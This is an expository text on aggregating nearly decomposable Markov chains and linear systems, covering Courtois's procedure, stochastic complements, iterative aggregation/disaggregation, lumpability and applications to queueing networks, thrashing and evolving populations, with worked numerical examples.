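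The cohesiveness is 0.9903 for block A and 0.9803 for block B. Each value is a weighted average of the row sums of the block's square submatrix, where each row sum is the probability of staying in the block from one state. For A, the row sums are 0.97 for state 1 and 1 for the other state. A walker who has stayed in A for a long time is in state 1 with probability 0.322, slightly less than the equilibrium share of 1/3, because walkers can leave A only from state 1. The weighted average is therefore 0.322 × 0.97 + 0.678 × 1 = 0.9903.

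Courtois holds that a matrix is nearly completely decomposable into indecomposable blocks if and only if the cohesiveness of every block is sufficiently close to 1. A block's cohesiveness is a weighted average of its row sums, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them, and one can often skip computing the eigenvalues. It is enough for the smallest row sum in any block to be much larger than its distance from 1. In the four-state chain, that row sum is 0.968 and its distance from 1 is 0.032. Courtois used this test for networks of queues, where the row sums depend on service rates and routing probabilities that an engineer may know in advance.

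However, cohesiveness is an incomplete guide to the size of the error. In the modified chain, where B settles slowly, all the row sums are the same as before and B's cohesiveness is slightly higher, at 0.9825. In the terms of Yu and colleagues, cohesiveness measures retention and contains almost no information about mixing. Courtois's criterion covers mixing by requiring each block to be indecomposable, but this is sufficient only in the limit of small ε, because a block can be indecomposable and still very close to splitting.

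### Bounds on the totals

An analyst who needs a guarantee for a particular matrix can compute bounds instead of an order of magnitude. The method of Dayar and Stewart bounds the block totals from above and below without using the proportions within each block. In Courtois's eight-state matrix, the three states of the first block move to the second block with probabilities 0.0009, 0.0009 and 0.0003, so the aggregate rate between these blocks is at least 0.0003 whatever the proportions of the three states. The method keeps this guaranteed part, assigns the uncertain remainder to one extra state, and calculates how high or low each block total could be, depending on where the remainder goes.

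Dayar and Stewart warn that the bounds will generally not be tight, because the reduced matrix is very sensitive to small changes. But the bounds can be exact for some blocks. In the eight-state matrix, every state outside the third block enters it with a total probability of 0.0001, and every state inside leaves with the same probability. The block's total stationary probability is therefore exactly one half, however probability is divided among the states within each block.

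Truffet (1997), in *Near Complete Decomposability*, used stochastic comparison to bound the error of Courtois's method. Truffet notes that the method is approximate in many cases but exact for some queueing networks.

### Exact proportions

The error in block B has a simple cause. When Courtois cuts the blocks apart, the probability of 0.032 with which state 4 leaves B has to go somewhere, and he returns it to state 4. In the actual chain, a walker who leaves from state 4 always comes back through state 3. Returning the 0.032 to state 3 instead gives the square

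| From | To 3 | To 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.332 | 0.668 |

with equilibrium proportions 0.399 and 0.601. These are the true ones. The remaining steps then give the exact answer for all four states.

Aldhaheri (1994), in *Aggregation/Disaggregation Methods for Computing the Stationary Distribution of Markov Chains*, points out that infinitely many block-diagonal matrices satisfy the definition of Q* for a given chain. All of them are close to Q when ε is small, but their proportions can differ by order ε.

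Carl Meyer's *stochastic complement*, published in 1989, is the choice that makes the proportions exact. It describes the chain as seen by an observer who watches only while the walker is inside one block and skips all the time spent elsewhere. Let R be the part of Q that links the states outside the block to one another. The stochastic complement of block I is

S(I) = Q(I, I) + Q(I, outside) (1 − R)⁻¹ Q(outside, I),

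where 1 stands for the identity matrix. The first term covers moves that stay in the block. In the second, the walker leaves, wanders outside for any number of steps and returns. The inverse adds up excursions of every length, since (1 − R)⁻¹ = 1 + R + R² + …. Meyer's theorems, which Tifenbach sets out in a thesis on algorithms for nearly uncoupled chains, justify solving each complement separately and coupling the results through an aggregate matrix.

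An exact aggregate matrix for the stationary distribution exists for any irreducible chain and any grouping of its states, even without weak coupling. Weak coupling lets one approximate the proportions within a block from that block alone. The exact complement of a small block requires an inverse that involves all the other states, so computing it directly may take nearly as much work as solving the original chain. The exact aggregate gives only long-run probabilities. It may not predict how the block totals change before the chain reaches its stationary distribution, because the proportions within blocks may still be changing.

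Aldhaheri derives an exact reduced system in another way, using a change of variables that separates the block totals from the remaining detail. The reduced matrix has the right stationary totals, but it can contain negative entries, as in Aldhaheri's example with six states in three blocks, so its entries are not always transition probabilities. The matrix includes an inverse, which Aldhaheri approximates step by step. Stopping after k steps leaves an error of order εᵏ⁺¹.

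### Repeating the procedure

Feeding the estimate back into the calculation removes the error with less computation. Takahashi proposed such a method in 1975, and Vantilborgh proposed another in 1981. The best-known version is by Koury, McAllister and Stewart. Kalantzis, Squillante and Wu (2025) describe it in detail in *On Mixed-Precision Iterative Methods and Analysis for Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Processes*.

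The method starts from any reasonable guess for the probabilities of all the states. The aggregation step takes the proportions within each block from this guess, uses them to build the aggregate matrix, and solves it for the block totals. The method then scales each block to its new total. So far this is Courtois's procedure with different proportions. Next, the disaggregation step solves each block again, one at a time, now including the probability that flows in from the other blocks. This changes the proportions, and the cycle repeats with the improved guess.

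The four-state chain is an unusually easy case for this method because all probability enters each block through a single state. The distribution of the inflow is therefore known even when its amount is not. After one pass the proportions within each block are exact, and the next aggregation gives the exact totals. In larger chains, the inflow arrives at many states in uncertain proportions, so the method has to run for several cycles.

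Stewart and colleagues analysed a closely related method and explain why it needs both the block solutions and the aggregation. The error in the current guess has a component along the slow modes and another along the fast modes. Solving the blocks with their inflow reduces the fast component by a factor of order ε, but may reduce the slow component only gradually. Aggregation removes most of the slow component, provided the proportions are already good. Applying it twice in a row achieves nothing more, because the proportions have not changed in between.

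They tested the method on a small version of the computer model, with six terminals and 22 states, starting from a vector of ones. In the table, one cycle is an aggregation followed by one pass through the blocks.

| Cycles completed | Slow component of error | Fast component of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
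| 4 | 8.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 5 | 6.0 × 10⁻¹² | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Each cycle after the first cuts the slow component by a factor of about 140. The version with 1,116 states converged more slowly, taking 36 steps to reach ten correct decimal places with one pass through the blocks after each aggregation, and 25 with three passes. Stewart and colleagues found that the passes reduced the slow component more than their theory predicted, and could not explain why.

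Kalantzis and colleagues prove that each cycle of the Koury–McAllister–Stewart method reduces the error by a factor of order ε, under conditions much like those of Stewart and colleagues. The method therefore converges faster when the coupling is weaker, while simpler iterations converge more slowly. In the most weakly coupled version of the four-state chain, for example, repeatedly multiplying a starting vector by Q takes about 17,700 steps to come close to the stationary distribution. Weak coupling also makes the original equations ill-conditioned, so small rounding errors can cause large errors in the answer. *A Revised Stochastic Complementation Algorithm for Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Chains* reports that many methods lose accuracy for this reason, and presents a version of Meyer's approach that avoids the loss.

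Stewart and colleagues prove convergence only for a sufficiently small ε and a sufficiently good starting guess. Aldhaheri, who invented the new algorithm, compared it with the methods of Koury, Takahashi and Vantilborgh, allowing each 50 iterations, and reports that the three older methods did not converge in some cases. In 2009, Marek, Mayer and Pultarová, in *Convergence Issues in the Theory and Practice of Iterative Aggregation/Disaggregation Methods*, still considered the convergence theory insufficiently developed, although they described the methods as efficient in practice.

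Each cycle requires solving every block, so a method that needs few cycles can still be slow. Leutenegger and Horton (1994), in *On the Utility of the Multi-Level Algorithm*, found that the Koury–McAllister–Stewart method usually gives a fairly accurate answer after one cycle if the chain is nearly decomposable. They compared it with a multi-level algorithm, which merges strongly linked states two or three at a time and repeats this on the merged states until the chain is very small. On a chain of 1,000 states, the multi-level algorithm needed much less arithmetic. Its performance hardly changed as the coupling grew stronger, whereas the most exacting versions of the older method quickly became slower.

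In a second experiment, on a model of a computer with 20 terminals, the older method needed less computation as the coupling grew stronger, a result Leutenegger and Horton called counter-intuitive. Strengthening the coupling had moved most of the probability into the blocks with few states, and the large blocks, which now held almost none, took hardly any work to solve. The amount of computation therefore depends on where the probability ends up as well as on ε.

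Kalantzis and colleagues instead reduce the time each cycle takes. They solve the blocks in low-precision arithmetic, which modern graphics processors do very quickly, and then iterate further to correct the result. In simulations of such processors, this cut computing times by orders of magnitude compared with the best earlier methods.

### Beyond probabilities

All these methods concern Markov chains, in which total probability never changes. Iwasaki and Bhandari extended the basic procedure to stable linear systems in continuous time, where each variable's rate of change is a weighted sum of the variables. An example is the temperatures in a building that loses heat to the outside. An isolated block of such a system has no equilibrium other than zero, so the proportions among its variables come from its slowest-decaying mode.

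Suppose a block has two variables that obey x₁′ = −4x₁ + 1.5x₂ and x₂′ = 2x₁ − 2x₂, where the prime denotes a rate of change. Its modes decay at rates 1 and 5. In the slower mode, x₂ is always twice x₁. The aggregate variable is the sum y = x₁ + x₂, and adding the two equations gives y′ = −2x₁ − 0.5x₂. Once the faster mode has decayed, x₁ is y/3 and x₂ is 2y/3, so the equation becomes y′ = −y. The same kind of substitution works for weak links to other blocks. If the first equation also contained the term 0.01x₃, where x₃ belongs to another block, one would replace x₃ with its share of that block's sum.

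Under the two eigenvalue conditions described earlier, each block must have a single slowest mode, and that mode must decay more slowly than the discarded modes of every other block. The example block's slowest mode decays at rate 1, so an aggregate model could not combine this block with one whose modes decay at rates 0.1 and 0.5, because the discarded mode at rate 0.5 decays more slowly.

Iwasaki and Bhandari relax both conditions by allowing a block to have more than one aggregate variable. The analyst chooses a threshold decay rate and keeps every mode that decays more slowly. A block with three such modes gets three aggregate variables, and the original variables become approximate linear combinations of them. In the case just described, a threshold of 2 would keep three of the four modes, so the model would be only slightly simpler.

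Using the sum of a block's variables as its aggregate also assumes that the variables don't cancel out. Probabilities always meet this condition because they can't be negative. In other systems, a block's slow mode may push its variables in opposite directions. If two variables settle at equal and opposite values, their sum is zero whatever the size of the deviation, so the model needs another combination, such as their difference. Iwasaki and Bhandari expected sums and other simple linear functions to cover a large share of everyday cases. They did not estimate the error of their procedure, and named an analysis like Courtois's for Markov chains as the next task.

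## How does the theory extend to several levels, one-way influence and computer systems?

The aggregate matrix that Courtois's procedure produces may itself be nearly decomposable. If so, the analyst can group the aggregate variables into larger blocks and apply the procedure again, and can keep doing this as long as each new aggregate matrix is nearly decomposable.

### Blocks within blocks

Suppose that a building has two wings with two rooms each. Courtois, who credits the observation to Simon and Ando, describes such systems by a matrix with three orders of magnitude. In the version below, each letter stands for a whole square of entries, which are large (L), medium (M) or small (S):

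| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Room 1** | L | M | S | S |
| **Room 2** | M | L | S | S |
| **Room 3** | S | S | L | M |
| **Room 4** | S | S | M | L |

The first aggregation gives four variables, one for each room, and the second gives two, one for each wing. Each level has its own coupling strength and its own sequence of times. Each wing starts to move towards its internal balance when its rooms stop behaving as if they were isolated. The cubicles within each room must have settled by then, and the rooms within each wing must have settled by the time the wings stop behaving as if they were isolated.

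For example, let every room have two cubicles. At each step, a person moves to the other cubicle of the same room with probability 0.25, to the other room of the wing with probability 0.0025, and to the other wing with probability 0.000025, choosing evenly among the cubicles there. The imbalances then fade as follows:

| Imbalance between | Eigenvalue | Has lost a tenth by step | Is below a hundredth by step |
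|---|---|---|---|
| Cubicles of a room | 0.497 | 1 | 7 |
| Rooms of a wing | 0.995 | 21 | 915 |
| Wings | 0.99995 | about 2,100 | about 92,000 |

The cubicles settle by step 7, well before the rooms have noticeably changed, and the rooms settle by step 915, before the wings have noticeably changed. If the wings were coupled ten times as strongly, the imbalance between them would have shrunk 10% by about step 210, when the rooms in each wing were still far from balanced. There would then be no period in which a wing had settled internally but still looked isolated.

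The analyst works from the bottom up, first solving each room, then using the results to build and solve a small matrix for each wing, and finally solving a matrix for the two wings. The long-run probability of a cubicle is the wing's total probability multiplied by the room's share of the wing and the cubicle's share of the room.

### Influence in one direction

So far the links between blocks have been weak in both directions, but in many systems one block strongly affects another and is only weakly affected in return. If the blocks are suitably ordered, the matrix has small entries on one side of the diagonal squares but may have large ones on the other. Ando and Fisher proved in 1963, according to Courtois, that the Simon-Ando results also hold for such systems. In the short run one can ignore the weak feedback, but not the strong influence. In the long run the feedback matters, but one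 can analyse it with aggregate variables.

Fisher and Ando had presented both results in 1962 as theorems on *ceteris paribus*. The Simon-Ando theorem covers weak links in both directions. Under the one-way theorem, an analyst can take outside variables as given even when they strongly influence the system, provided the system acts on them only weakly.

One of their examples concerns arms races. Following Lewis Richardson, they let each country's stock of arms depend on past stocks. They number the races so that at least one country in each later race also responds to an earlier one, while influence in the other direction is weak. Suppose that A and B are great powers and C and D are smaller neighbours. Each row of the table gives the weights that determine a country's next stock:

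| Next stock of | A now | B now | C now | D now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Without the feedback of 0.01, the great powers could hold 100 units each indefinitely, and C and D would settle at 56.25 and 18.75, a ratio of three to one. With the feedback, if all four start from these stocks, the great powers' total is only 3 per cent higher after ten periods but 32 per cent higher after a hundred. C's share of C and D's combined stock rises only from 75.0 to 75.1 per cent. Dropping the weight of 0.3 instead would give wrong results from the first period, because C and D would appear to disarm.

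Since the shares are nearly constant, two totals are enough to describe the long run. Let G be the great powers' total and H the neighbours' total. A holds half of G and C holds three quarters of H, so in the next period G becomes G + 0.0075H and H becomes 0.15G + 0.6H. This smaller model grows by 0.28 per cent per period, the same rate as the full model.

Fisher and Ando, whom Courtois quotes, thought the short-run result alone would be "useful but not very remarkable", because it would mean only that weak influences take a long time to matter. More surprisingly, proportions within a block survive even after the neglected influences have changed its size. Fisher and Ando extend the argument to the social sciences, where each discipline takes as given what another studies. Research within one discipline may still have value if the feedback between, say, politics and the economy is weak, but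 the theorems can't establish that it is.

In 1962 the theorems were known to hold only for linear systems. Fisher (1963), in *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale*, obtained similar results for the long-run behaviour of one class of nonlinear systems. He started from Robert Solow and Paul Samuelson's model of balanced growth and reinterpreted it as a model of prices.

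### Networks of queues

Courtois applied the theory mainly to computers that run several programs at once. He modelled such a machine as a closed network of queues, in which a fixed number of jobs circulate among servers such as the processor or a disk. Each server handles one job at a time while its other jobs wait. Service times are random, and the chance that a service ends in the next instant does not depend on how long it has already lasted. The state of the network is the number of jobs at each server, so a network with 20 jobs and five servers has 10,626 states.

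In the layout that matters most here, jobs alternate between a central server, number 0, and one of the others. Let μₖ be the number of jobs that server k can complete per unit of time, and pₖ the probability that a job leaving the central server goes to server k. Servers 0 to k act as one aggregate server towards the rest if

min(μ₁, …, μₖ) ≫ μₖ₊₁ and μ₀(p₁ + … + pₖ − pₖ₊₁) ≫ μₖ₊₁,

where ≫ means "is much larger than". So the servers inside the group must work much faster than the next one outside, and the central server must send jobs to them much more often. If both conditions hold for every k, the network has a full hierarchy of levels. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because Courtois derived them from his test on the smallest row sums.

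The lowest aggregate consists of servers 0 and 1. If n jobs circulate between them, the probability that j are at server 0 is proportional to (μ₁/μ₀p₁)ʲ. This gives the fraction of time server 0 is busy, and hence the rate at which the pair sends jobs to server 2. When μ₁ equals μ₀p₁, all divisions of the jobs are equally likely, so server 0 is busy half the time with one job and 80 per cent of the time with four. The pair therefore acts on server 2 like a single server whose speed depends on how many jobs it holds.

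The next level combines this aggregate server with server 2, and so on. For 20 jobs and five servers, this replaces the 10,626 equations with 80 small problems of at most 21 states each. Courtois's method also allows service rates and routing probabilities to vary with queue length. He conjectured that it would remain a good approximation for other distributions of service times at the upper levels, since the combined output of many servers tends to look random.

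### Memory hierarchies

A computer's memory usually consists of several levels, from a small fast one to large slow ones. The processor works only with information in the fastest level. When a program needs an item stored elsewhere, the machine copies the *page*, the block that contains the item, into fast memory. In Courtois's model, the programs are the jobs, the fast memory is server 0, and the equipment that fetches pages from level k is server k.

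The first condition holds because the levels differ greatly in speed. The second depends on how programs use memory. Leaving queues aside, the average time per reference is

1/μ₀ + p₁/μ₁ + p₂/μ₂ + …,

so anyone who wants a fast machine will try to make references to slow levels rare. Programs help, because at any stage they mostly use a small part of their information, and that part changes slowly. Engineers call this property *locality*. Once a page has arrived, many references to fast memory usually follow before the program needs another. Rules for replacing pages, such as discarding the one that has gone unused for longest, take advantage of this. Near-decomposability is therefore partly a result of design.

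Courtois notes that if the levels differ in speed but programs use the slow ones often, the matrix takes Ando and Fisher's one-way form. The fast group sends many jobs to the slow server, which returns them only at its own slow rate. An aggregate model can still be built, but it must retain the fast group's strong influence on the slow server.

### Thrashing

A computer is *thrashing* when it spends so much time moving pages that it does little useful work. Courtois studied this in a hypothetical machine shared by users at terminals. Its fast memory has room for 48 pages, and a rotating drum holds the rest. A request takes an average of 1.39 seconds of processor time, and a user waits an average of 32 seconds before making the next one. Courtois took these averages, and the rate at which programs ask for new pages, from measurements of a real time-sharing system. If there are far fewer than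 about 300 terminals, they interact weakly enough with the processor and memory for aggregation.

At the lower level, Courtois holds the number of programs in fast memory constant and calculates how often the processor is busy. Adding a program makes it more likely that at least one is ready to run. But it also leaves less space for each, so programs need missing pages more often, and because of locality this rate rises increasingly steeply as the space shrinks. Beyond some number of programs, this second effect is stronger, and adding another program reduces how often the processor is busy.

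At the upper level, the processor and memory become one server, whose speed depends on how many requests are pending. The table gives Courtois's results for 20 terminals under different limits on the number of programs in fast memory. The response times in the last column follow from his averages and the 32-second pause.

| Limit on programs | Pages each at the limit | Average requests pending | Average response time |
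|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 12 | 48 seconds |
| 2 | 24 | 7.49 | 19 seconds |
| 3 | 16 | 5.25 | 11 seconds |
| 4 | 12 | 5.71 | 13 seconds |
| 10 | 4 | 15.7 | about 2 minutes |
| 20 | 2 | 19.1 | about 11 minutes |

The best limit is three programs. A single program would gain little from having more than about seven pages in memory, but the machine as a whole performs best when each program has 16. A missing page causes a longer delay when programs share the drum, because they may have to queue for it.

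The collapse at high limits results from a feedback loop between the two levels. Once the number of pending requests passes the point where the aggregate server is fastest, each new request slows the server, so requests accumulate and slow it further. The limit on programs stops this process by preventing the server's speed from falling below a minimum.

Courtois finds the possible equilibria by comparing the server's speed with the rate of new requests, which falls as more users wait. The two rates can be equal at up to three levels of congestion. The lowest and highest are stable because, if a few extra requests arrive, the server completes requests faster than new ones come in and congestion falls back. At the middle level, a small increase leads to further increases. With 20 terminals and a limit of three programs, the system spends most of its time near one of the stable levels, and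 Courtois conjectured that it moves back and forth between them. With fewer terminals, only the low level exists, so average congestion rises sharply once the number of terminals passes a critical value.

Peter Denning had analysed thrashing in 1968 in terms of page traffic. The two-level model adds the load from the terminals, so it indicates when heavy page traffic will make the whole system collapse. The machine was hypothetical, so the model explains a mechanism but was not tested against observed cases of thrashing.

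### Dijkstra's levels of abstraction

Edsger Dijkstra had proposed building an operating system, the software that manages a computer's hardware, in layers. Each layer hides some detail of the machine from the layers above. The lowest layer of his own system shared the processor among the programs above it, so each could be written as if it had a processor to itself. The next layer hid the difference between fast memory and the slower magnetic drum. A layer can use only the layers below it, so the designer has to decide which details to hide first.

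Courtois suggested two criteria for ordering layers of software. First, a resource belongs in a lower layer if it makes the layers above easier to write, and he expected programs to use such resources often. Second, a program that controls a device must keep up with it, so the program should rely on resources at least as fast as the device and use slower ones only rarely. Both criteria put fast, frequently used resources at the bottom, as do the conditions for aggregating servers. He therefore conjectured that in many cases the criteria for ordering layers and for aggregating resources are the same.

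If so, a designer could estimate the performance of the lower layers before the upper ones existed, using only usage rates and hardware speeds. The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a convenient layer will be used often. A layer that handles rare errors, for instance, may simplify a programmer's work considerably but seldom run, so its usage rate would be a poor guide to its proper place among the layers.

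## When is aggregation exact, and when does it fail?

All the methods so far rely on weak coupling to make an aggregate model approximately right. Some systems aggregate exactly, however strongly their blocks are coupled. In these systems, all states in a block have the same total probability of moving to any given other block. A Markov chain with this property is *strongly lumpable* with respect to the grouping. The standard definition comes from John Kemeny and Laurie Snell's textbook on Markov chains.

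### Uniform coupling

In the original four-state chain, block A leaks only from state 1 and block B only from state 4. Now let both states of A leak 0.01 per step and both states of B leak 0.02:

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.68 |

In the altered chain, A keeps 99 per cent of its total at each step and receives 2 per cent of B's, whatever the proportions inside the blocks. The totals therefore follow a two-state Markov chain that moves from A to B with probability 0.01 and back with probability 0.02. Courtois's procedure gave the same aggregate matrix for the original chain, but there its forecast of 0.944 for the total in A six steps after a start in state 1 was too high. In the altered chain that forecast is exact for a start in either state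 1 or state 2.

The law for the totals stays exact even when the leaks are raised thirtyfold, to 0.3 and 0.6. From any start in A, the total in A goes from 1 to 0.70, 0.67 and then 0.667. The blocks come into balance within about three steps, so they never behave as if they were isolated.

Only the totals are exact. In the altered chain, state 1 holds 34.4 per cent of A's probability in the long run, compared with 33.3 per cent in the isolated block, so multiplying A's total by the isolated block's shares still gives slightly wrong estimates for single states.

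Either weak or uniform coupling between blocks can therefore allow a small model. If the coupling is weak, the states of a block may leak at different rates, because the proportions inside the block settle before much has leaked. Those proportions don't matter when the coupling is uniform, because the leak doesn't depend on them.

Uniformity is a demanding condition because every state in a block must have the same total probability of moving to each other block. In the model of a time-shared computer with 1,116 states in 51 blocks, this requires 53,250 equations to hold. That many equations usually hold exactly only for a reason, such as a symmetry. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, call lumpability the exception rather than the rule.

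When a grouping is not lumpable, the probability of moving to a given block usually depends on earlier blocks as well as the current one. In an example from the same work, states b and c form one block and a stands alone. The process can move from b to c but never from c to b, and the two states have different probabilities of moving to a. The longer the process has stayed in the block, the more likely it is to be in c, so its chance of returning to a depends on how long ago it left a.

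A chain can also be *weakly lumpable*, meaning that the sequence of blocks is a Markov chain for at least one initial distribution. Rosas and colleagues give an example with four equally likely states, in which states 1 and 2 form block A and states 3 and 4 form block B. States 1 and 3 always lead to A, states 2 and 4 always lead to B, and each state of the destination block is equally likely. The current state therefore determines the next block, but the grouping discards all the information that would help to predict it. The sequence of blocks is still a Markov chain, but it is statistically the same as a series of fair coin tosses.

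### Approximate lumping

When the states in a block move to other blocks at different rates, an analyst can replace those rates with an average. *Edge-based mean-field approximation of dynamics on networks via approximate lumping* (Timár, Ward and Péter Simon, not Herbert Simon, 2026) applies this idea to processes such as epidemics. If each of 100 people is either healthy or infected, the full Markov chain has 2¹⁰⁰ states. The paper groups states that have the same number of infected people and the same number of links between two healthy people, between two infected people, and between a healthy and an infected person.

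A grouping is exactly lumpable if there is an aggregate matrix q such that

QG = Gq,

where G has a row for each state and a column for each block, with a 1 where the state belongs to the block and 0 elsewhere. The left side lists each state's actual total rate of moving into each block, and the right side lists the rate that the aggregate model assigns to it. Timár and colleagues measure the discrepancy by the Frobenius norm of QG − Gq, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They take the plain average over the states of each block, which makes this norm as small as possible.

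Courtois's procedure instead weights each state by its share of the isolated block's equilibrium. For the original four-state chain, the two methods give:

| Average | Rate from A to B | Rate from B to A | Norm of discrepancy | Long-run total in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.044 | 0.516 |
| Weighted by equilibrium shares | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.046 | 0.667 |

The true long-run total is 0.658, so the method with the smaller discrepancy gives a much worse forecast. The norm weights both states of A equally, but a walker who has settled in A spends about two thirds of the time in state 2, which has no exit. The plain average is right only for a walker who is equally likely to be in either state. So the norm measures how far a grouping is from exact lumpability, but does not bound the error of later predictions. Timár and colleagues show that well-known approximations for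 epidemics and similar processes are special cases of their method, but leave the accuracy of these approximations to future work.

Shpak and colleagues had already contrasted the two formulas. They derived the plain average as a least-squares fit over all times, but expected the weighted average to be better after T1, when the blocks have settled. So they treat the least-squares result as a heuristic for building an aggregate matrix, not as proof that the plain average is better.

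### Hidden slow modes and wrong partitions

When a block settles too slowly inside for aggregation to work, the analyst has often misplaced its boundary. Suppose three states stand in a row. At each step the process moves between states 1 and 2 with probability 0.001 in either direction, and between states 2 and 3 with probability 0.01. The table compares two groupings after 100 steps, using Courtois's procedure to build the aggregate model.

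| Grouping | Prediction | Model | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {3} | In state 3, after starting in the block {1, 2} | 0.260 | 0.026 from state 1, 0.414 from state 2 |
| {1} and {2, 3} | In state 1, after starting in the block {2, 3} | 0.046 | 0.065 from state 2, 0.026 from state 3 |

The first grouping puts the system's slowest mode inside a block. In isolation, the imbalance between states 1 and 2 has an eigenvalue of 0.998, while the imbalance between the blocks has an eigenvalue of only 0.985 in the model. The second grouping splits the row at its weakest link, and its errors are at most 0.02. Both models give the correct long-run totals, so comparing long-run averages would not reveal the first model's errors before the system settles.

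Sometimes no grouping is right. Suppose a person in a corridor of ten rooms with identical doors moves to each neighbouring room with probability 0.25 per step. The six largest eigenvalues of the transition matrix are 1, 0.976, 0.905, 0.794, 0.655 and 0.500. They decrease gradually, so no spectral gap separates slow modes from fast ones. If the corridor were divided into two halves, people would begin to cross between them while the rooms within each half were still far from balanced.

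### Two rare steps in a row

Rare transitions can also matter in combination. In an example adapted from *Time Scale Decomposition* (Lou, Rohlicek and colleagues, 1985), a process in state 1 moves to state 2 with probability 0.01 per step. From state 2, it returns to state 1 with probability 0.5, moves to state 3 with probability 0.01, and otherwise stays in state 2. It never leaves state 3.

The simplest form of aggregation sets both rare probabilities to zero when computing the settled proportions. State 2 then empties into state 1 and has a share of zero, so the average rate of moving on to state 3 is also zero. This model predicts that a process starting in state 1 never reaches state 3, but the process actually gets there after 5,200 steps on average. If both rare probabilities are ten times smaller, the average rises to 502,000 steps, almost a hundred times as long, because one rare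 move has to follow another. The slow mode depends on ε², while the aggregate model keeps only effects of order ε.

Coderch, Willsky and colleagues (1983), in *Hierarchical aggregation of linear systems with multiple time scales*, had found an approximation that covers several time-scales at once, under a stability condition. Lou and colleagues considered that work very important, but thought its probabilistic meaning was obscure for Markov chains and doubted that it was practical to compute. They proposed splitting state 2 into two copies, one for visits that end in state 1 and one for visits that end in state 3. About 2 per cent of visits to state 2 end in state 3, so the probability of moving from state 1 to the second copy is about 0.0002 per step, and the aggregate model now includes it. Their method agreed with the earlier one in every example they tried, but relied on two unproved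 conjectures. Landim and Xu (2015), in *Metastability of finite state Markov chains*, later presented a recursive procedure that finds a sequence of increasing time-scales.

An easier remedy in this small case is to group states 1 and 2 into one block and keep the move from 1 to 2 in the calculation. State 2 then has a share of about 2 per cent, and the predicted wait is 5,100 steps. The failure comes from discarding a rare transition before checking whether anything depends on it.

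### Nonlinear systems

Both routes to aggregation have counterparts in nonlinear systems. Zeigler and Weinberg (1970), in *System Theoretic Analysis of Models*, simulated a bacterium with more than 3,000 kinds of molecules by combining them into a few chemical pools. One pool contains an enzyme that turns substance A into substance B. Up to two molecules of B can attach to the enzyme and change its speed, so the enzyme has three forms, with rate constants k₀, k₁ and k₂ for zero, one and two attached molecules. The model is nonlinear because the speed of the reaction depends on products of concentrations.

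The total amount of enzyme predicts the reaction exactly, whatever the mixture of forms, only if the three constants are equal. This is the analogue of uniform coupling. Otherwise Zeigler and Weinberg assume that the three forms have reached a steady state, in which their proportions depend only on the concentration B. The pooled enzyme then works at the rate

K(B) = (k₀ + P₁k₁B + P₂k₂B²) / (1 + P₁B + P₂B²),

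where P₁ and P₂ measure how readily molecules of B attach. K is an average of the three constants, weighted by the settled proportions, as in Courtois's procedure. But the weights now change with B, which itself changes as the reaction proceeds. The formula is therefore accurate only if the forms adjust faster than B changes, and no single coupling strength or set of eigenvalues guarantees that they will.

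One can always avoid nonlinearity by tracking the probability distribution over a system's states instead of the variables themselves. As the project page *Markovian dynamics* explains, this distribution evolves linearly even when the system is nonlinear, so the theory of lumping applies to it. However, the resulting Markov process has infinitely many states.

### Evolving populations

Shpak and colleagues asked how often evolving populations meet Simon and Ando's conditions. In their model, a genotype is a string of n sites, each with two variants. A mutation changes one site, and a genotype's fitness determines how many offspring it leaves. The variables are the numbers of individuals with each genotype. One would expect the blocks to correspond to fitness peaks, since a population might settle quickly around one peak and cross only slowly to another.

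They tried blocks that contain all genotypes within a few mutations of a given one, and blocks whose members share the same variants at a few chosen sites. A system passes their test if the lowest rate of reproduction within any block is much greater than the highest rate at which any block's offspring land in other blocks. A wide range of cases pass if the mutation rate per site, μ, is far below 1/n. Even a population in which all genotypes are equally fit passes, so fitness peaks are unnecessary.

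This result is weaker than it seems because a low mutation rate also slows the movement inside the blocks, as Shpak and colleagues acknowledge. With five sites and equal fitness, the largest eigenvalue after 1 is 1 − 2μ, which occurs five times, once for each site. Two block totals can't represent five equally slow modes, and reducing μ slows all five by the same factor, so no spectral gap opens. In the terms of Yu and colleagues, the test measures retention but not mixing. Shpak and colleagues' estimate of the long-run distribution in this case had a mean-square error of about 0.08, which lower mutation rates did not reduce.

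Aggregation worked much better with two peaks of equal height and a fitness loss of 10 per cent for each mutation away from the nearer peak. The error was of order 10⁻² at μ = 0.01 and 10⁻⁵ at μ = 0.001. But most models of sequence evolution assume a mutation rate near 1/n, and aggregation is unlikely to be a close approximation at that rate. The blocks must also have similar average fitness, or the offspring of the fittest block will spread everywhere before the other blocks have settled. Every block in a landscape with two peaks and a wide valley must therefore include a peak, so there can be at most two blocks.

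Shpak and colleagues used the same model to test the two averaging formulas. One peak was slightly higher but sharp, so that each mutation reduced fitness by 90 per cent, while the other was a plateau on which a mutation reduced it by only 10 per cent. At μ = 0.1, the population ends up on the plateau because its mutants there survive. The plain average wrongly predicted the sharp peak, while the weighted average predicted the plateau, though with an error of nearly 0.2. At μ = 0.001, where the population ends up on the sharp peak, both formulas were accurate. Shpak and colleagues also suggest that the plain average can do better than the weighted one for some landscapes in which the blocks do not settle first.

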